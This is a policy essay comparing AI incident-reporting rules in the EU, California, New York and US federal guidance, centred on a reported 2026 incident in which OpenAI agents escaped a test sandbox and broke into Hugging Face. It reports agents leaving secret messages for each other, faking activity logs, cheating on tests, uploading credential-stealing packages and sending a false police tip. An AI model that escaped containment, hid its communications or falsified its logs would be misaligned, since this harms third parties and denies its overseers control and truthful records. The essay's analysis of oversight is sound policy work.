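Article 73 covers the kind of product that outside monitors often examine, but it will apply to almost nothing until the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. After that, a company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Commission's draft guidance assumes one system failing once, according to a critical article on Tech Policy Press. Harm that builds up through many small failures, or through several AI systems interacting, could go unreported.

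The American laws are about catastrophes. California, New York and Illinois all require reports of four kinds of event:

- someone steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result
- a catastrophic risk comes about, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage
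- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe

None of these reporting requirements would cover a biased hiring tool, wrong advice about voting or Grok's sexualised images. If a foreign government stole an unreleased model, the developer might not have to report it unless somebody got hurt.

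Lawmakers deliberately narrowed the reporting duty. In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that California had limited the reporting of hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill still covered potential harm. New York later adopted California's definition. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists other concessions to opponents, including the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030.

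The reports can be very short. California's SB 53 requires a developer to state the date of the incident, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, and to include a "short and plain" description. LawAI, a legal think tank, points out in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that the law doesn't let the state's Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

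### The Hugging Face breach

The laws got their first serious test in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had carried out the break-in.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. About 700 agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

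California did not require a report on the breach. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Nobody had died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide that category into three questions.

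1. Did the models deceive their developer? In July the public didn't know. The agents might simply have used every means available to finish the task.
2. Did this happen outside a test designed to provoke deception? Arguably yes, because the test was designed to measure hacking. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording of the law favours the narrower reading.
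3. Did it show a materially increased risk of catastrophe? Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited financial damage is a long way from mass casualties.

A report published in late August by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, provided evidence on the first question. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a good deal like deceiving the developer. California's position therefore depends mostly on the third question, which is a matter of judgement that the developer has to make first. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that this order is wrong. A developer has to investigate before it can know whether an incident qualifies, but a report is meant to give the government the facts needed to decide that.

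### Why the EU heard about it

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required it to, though only on narrow grounds.

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, but the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems and never adapted to models. Of the four harms in the definition, only "serious harm to property" could plausibly fit the Hugging Face breach. EU law appears to mean physical property, so the definition, read literally, would not have covered the breach.

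The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI signed both fill the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither binds a court. Their wording is easier to apply to an attack on a model than to an attack by one, although both mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment, which implies that the model itself can cause the breach. Bastians and Herbosch think a court should read the reporting duty in light of its purpose, which is to keep the regulator informed about dangers it can't see.

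A second difficulty is that the Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal model that it never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way and before the agents got into Hugging Face. On this argument, GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement brought the whole event within the Act, so OpenAI also had to report what the internal model had done.

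If the unreleased model had been the only one to escape, OpenAI could have argued that it owed the EU no report. This worries Bastians and Herbosch more than the July breach does, and rightly, because developers usually test their most powerful models before deciding whether to sell them.

OpenAI's other incidents suggest that companies already have a lot of discretion over what they report. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on this. But it did file one about agents that hijacked a German wiki, where nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI decided what to report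 by severity, one would expect it to have reported the RubyGems uploads rather than the wiki hijacking.

The EU's advantage over California lies in what happens after a report. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. California's attorney general is also investigating the breach, but has to use general powers that predate SB 53.

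### How the other incidents came to light

Several more cases emerged over the following months. Those in the table come from Fischer and Presta, Mission Local, and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

| Incident in 2026 | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it | OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later |
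| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters tied them to OpenAI | About four months |
| An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | OpenAI emailed a general government inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it | Google told the public after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment | Nearly two months |
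| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic detected it and told the police | More than two months |

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that the public learned of frontier AI incidents only from independent research, AI companies, breached firms and government evaluators. The brief cites this as a sign of serious gaps in the reporting laws.

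That inference needs some care because reports to California and the EU are confidential. Even if the laws worked perfectly, the public would not normally learn of an incident from a report. The better evidence of a gap is that Fischer and Presta could find no breakout that clearly met the states' definition, and that the RubyGems incident went unreported in the EU.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The annual totals will help only a little, because if one or two incidents qualify in a year, the state can hardly describe them in detail without revealing which companies were involved.

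Employees may be a better source, because they can reveal events that left no trace outside the company. SB 53 protects those who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the Commission had launched a whistleblower tool and was adding 38 people to the AI Office.

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, with access that no ordinary monitor has, and the faked logs show why such access is valuable. But OpenAI set the terms, and the investigators could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it provides little evidence about whether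 OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

### Checking developers against their own promises

Outsiders can do another kind of check without any access. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so anyone can compare a developer's framework with what it publishes about each new model.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to assessing every new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning the model a risk tier from one to three for each. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found no such tiers for the models OpenAI later released, and alleged at least three violations of SB 53. Fortune's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) confirms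 that the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mention no tiers.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

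This was a well-chosen target because the standard is clear and OpenAI wrote it, so the company can't dismiss it as an activist's invention. Still, missing tiers in public documents don't prove that OpenAI never assigned any. It may have done the assessments and kept them private, in which case the dispute is about what it promised to publish. California's attorney general could find out by asking the company. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, so the three alleged here would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

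Holding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their own rules and only have to keep them. Precise promises give watchdogs something to check, so vague ones are safer for the developer. If prosecutors only punish companies for breaking their promises, companies will probably make fewer promises. According to KQED, the latest safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. Comparing companies with one another, as the index does, at least exposes weak frameworks.

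### Washington asks for disclosure

No federal law clearly requires an American developer to report a breakout. In October 2026 the White House began asking for reports anyway.

The immediate cause was another disclosure from Anthropic. During testing, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

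The day after that appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance, which Hoefer describes in detail. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that made such an incident imminent or reasonably foreseeable. The definition excludes events in which a hostile outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agent was not the main cause.

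This is a much better definition than California's. It would clearly include the Hugging Face breach and very likely the visa applications, and a developer can apply it without predicting a catastrophe. Under the guidance, companies should also keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

Companies can ignore the task force's demand for reports. Hoefer mentions no statute or penalty behind it, though it sounds compulsory. The reports would also go to federal agencies, with no promise that the public will see them. Companies might even publish less than they do now, because they could answer criticism by saying that they had told the government.

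### Should near misses be reportable?

GovAI, LawAI, and Bastians and Herbosch all want developers to report near misses, but they differ on which ones. Bastians and Herbosch would include a near miss if it indicates a material increase in systemic risk. That is close to the California test, which did not require the Hugging Face breach to be reported.

LawAI's proposal is easier to enforce. It would require developers to report certain observable events whether or not they hurt anyone, including a model getting round its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and the theft of unreleased weights. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models, including those still in training. SB 53 now applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and outsiders can't tell whether the internal model behind the breach used that much computing. Developers would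 also have to report anything else they consider important to public safety. This requirement depends on candour, since a company can avoid forming an opinion about what is important, but LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

Industry groups complained about the burden before the current laws passed. In September 2025 a vice president of the Software & Information Industry Association called California's reporting duties vague and said they would add "a new layer of operational burdens", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The complaint is unconvincing for SB 53's incident reports, because they can be a paragraph long and few events will trigger them.

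This objection is stronger against a broad duty to report near misses. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If companies had to report every attempt, a small state office would receive thousands of trivial reports and could easily miss the one that mattered. A sensible compromise would be to require companies to report immediately when an agent reaches someone else's systems, and to summarize periodically the attempts their controls stopped. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar, in which the company sends a brief notice first and the details after it has dealt with the emergency.

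OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers loss-of-control events like the July breach. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later laws, and they want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law failed by that measure in the July breach, because the state learned what it knows from OpenAI's public account and the investigators OpenAI let in.

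### Who investigates, and who is protected

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. LawAI proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, hire outside experts, examine the systems involved and publish what it finds. Developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years.

The restrictions on METR and Redwood Research are the strongest argument for an investigator with legal powers, who could have started in May, when OpenAI first saw something odd, and asked what managers did about it. The practical obstacle is expertise, because few organisations can reconstruct what hundreds of AI agents did, and some of those work with the developers by invitation. A state that hired them would need rules on conflicts of interest, or it could face the problem that already affects contracted audits.

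Hoefer shares McGregor's worry that claimants could use a candid report against the company that wrote it. A safe harbour would encourage companies to report early by protecting them from some of the consequences. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one covering liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Bastians and Herbosch describe a stronger version, modelled on aviation, that shields the reporter from sanctions. They also describe a softer one, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. GovAI wants governments to pilot the idea first.

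A pilot is a good idea because the details of a safe harbour matter a great deal. It is reasonable to protect a company from punishment for what it admits in a report, but also protecting it from claims by the people or firms it harmed would leave them to bear their losses so that the government could get information. It also matters when the reporting deadline starts. Anthropic told Philadelphia's police about the false tip within weeks of detecting it, but took about two months to detect it, and the police criticised the overall delay. A safe harbour whose deadline runs only from detection would favour companies that make little effort to detect incidents.

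As with flaw disclosure, there is good reason to keep some details secret until someone has fixed the weakness, but that doesn't explain why other developers with the same weakness shouldn't be told about it. SB 53 lets the state share reports with the legislature and the federal government, but not with those developers. LawAI would let the state warn them confidentially and publish anonymised findings that outside researchers could check.

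### Open models and agents

All these proposals assume that developers can see what their models are doing. Developers of open models usually can't, because anyone can download and run the weights.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) mainly criticises New York's RAISE Act for deciding which models to cover by the money and computing power spent on training them. An agent built on a small, cheap model can still browse the web, control a computer or handle a firm's accounts. Matias and Zhang, who work with the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, would instead judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

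Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 study in which University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models, running on ordinary local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The study doesn't show that anyone has released such a worm. Matias and Zhang also cite the hundreds of thousands of agent tools that developers had published by early 2026. Those numbers measure exposure, and nobody knows how much harm has resulted.

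Even so, the case for independent reporting is stronger for agents built on open models than for frontier models. If such an agent damages someone's system, there may be no developer with logs, no company with a legal duty and no regulator expecting a report. The victim, a security researcher or the firm hosting the agent will be the first to notice. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to everyone who builds on, hosts or deploys a model, with an easy way to report and strong rules for disclosing conflicts of interest. They also warn that there are no agreed standards for describing or analysing incidents, so reports from so many sources would be hard to compare at first.

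CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has proposed giving the public an easily accessible way to report incidents, alongside compulsory and voluntary reporting by companies. California already has a public channel, but it accepts only critical safety incidents. A volunteer who discovered an agent breaking into a company's servers could use it only if the break-in met that threshold, which the Hugging Face breach did not.
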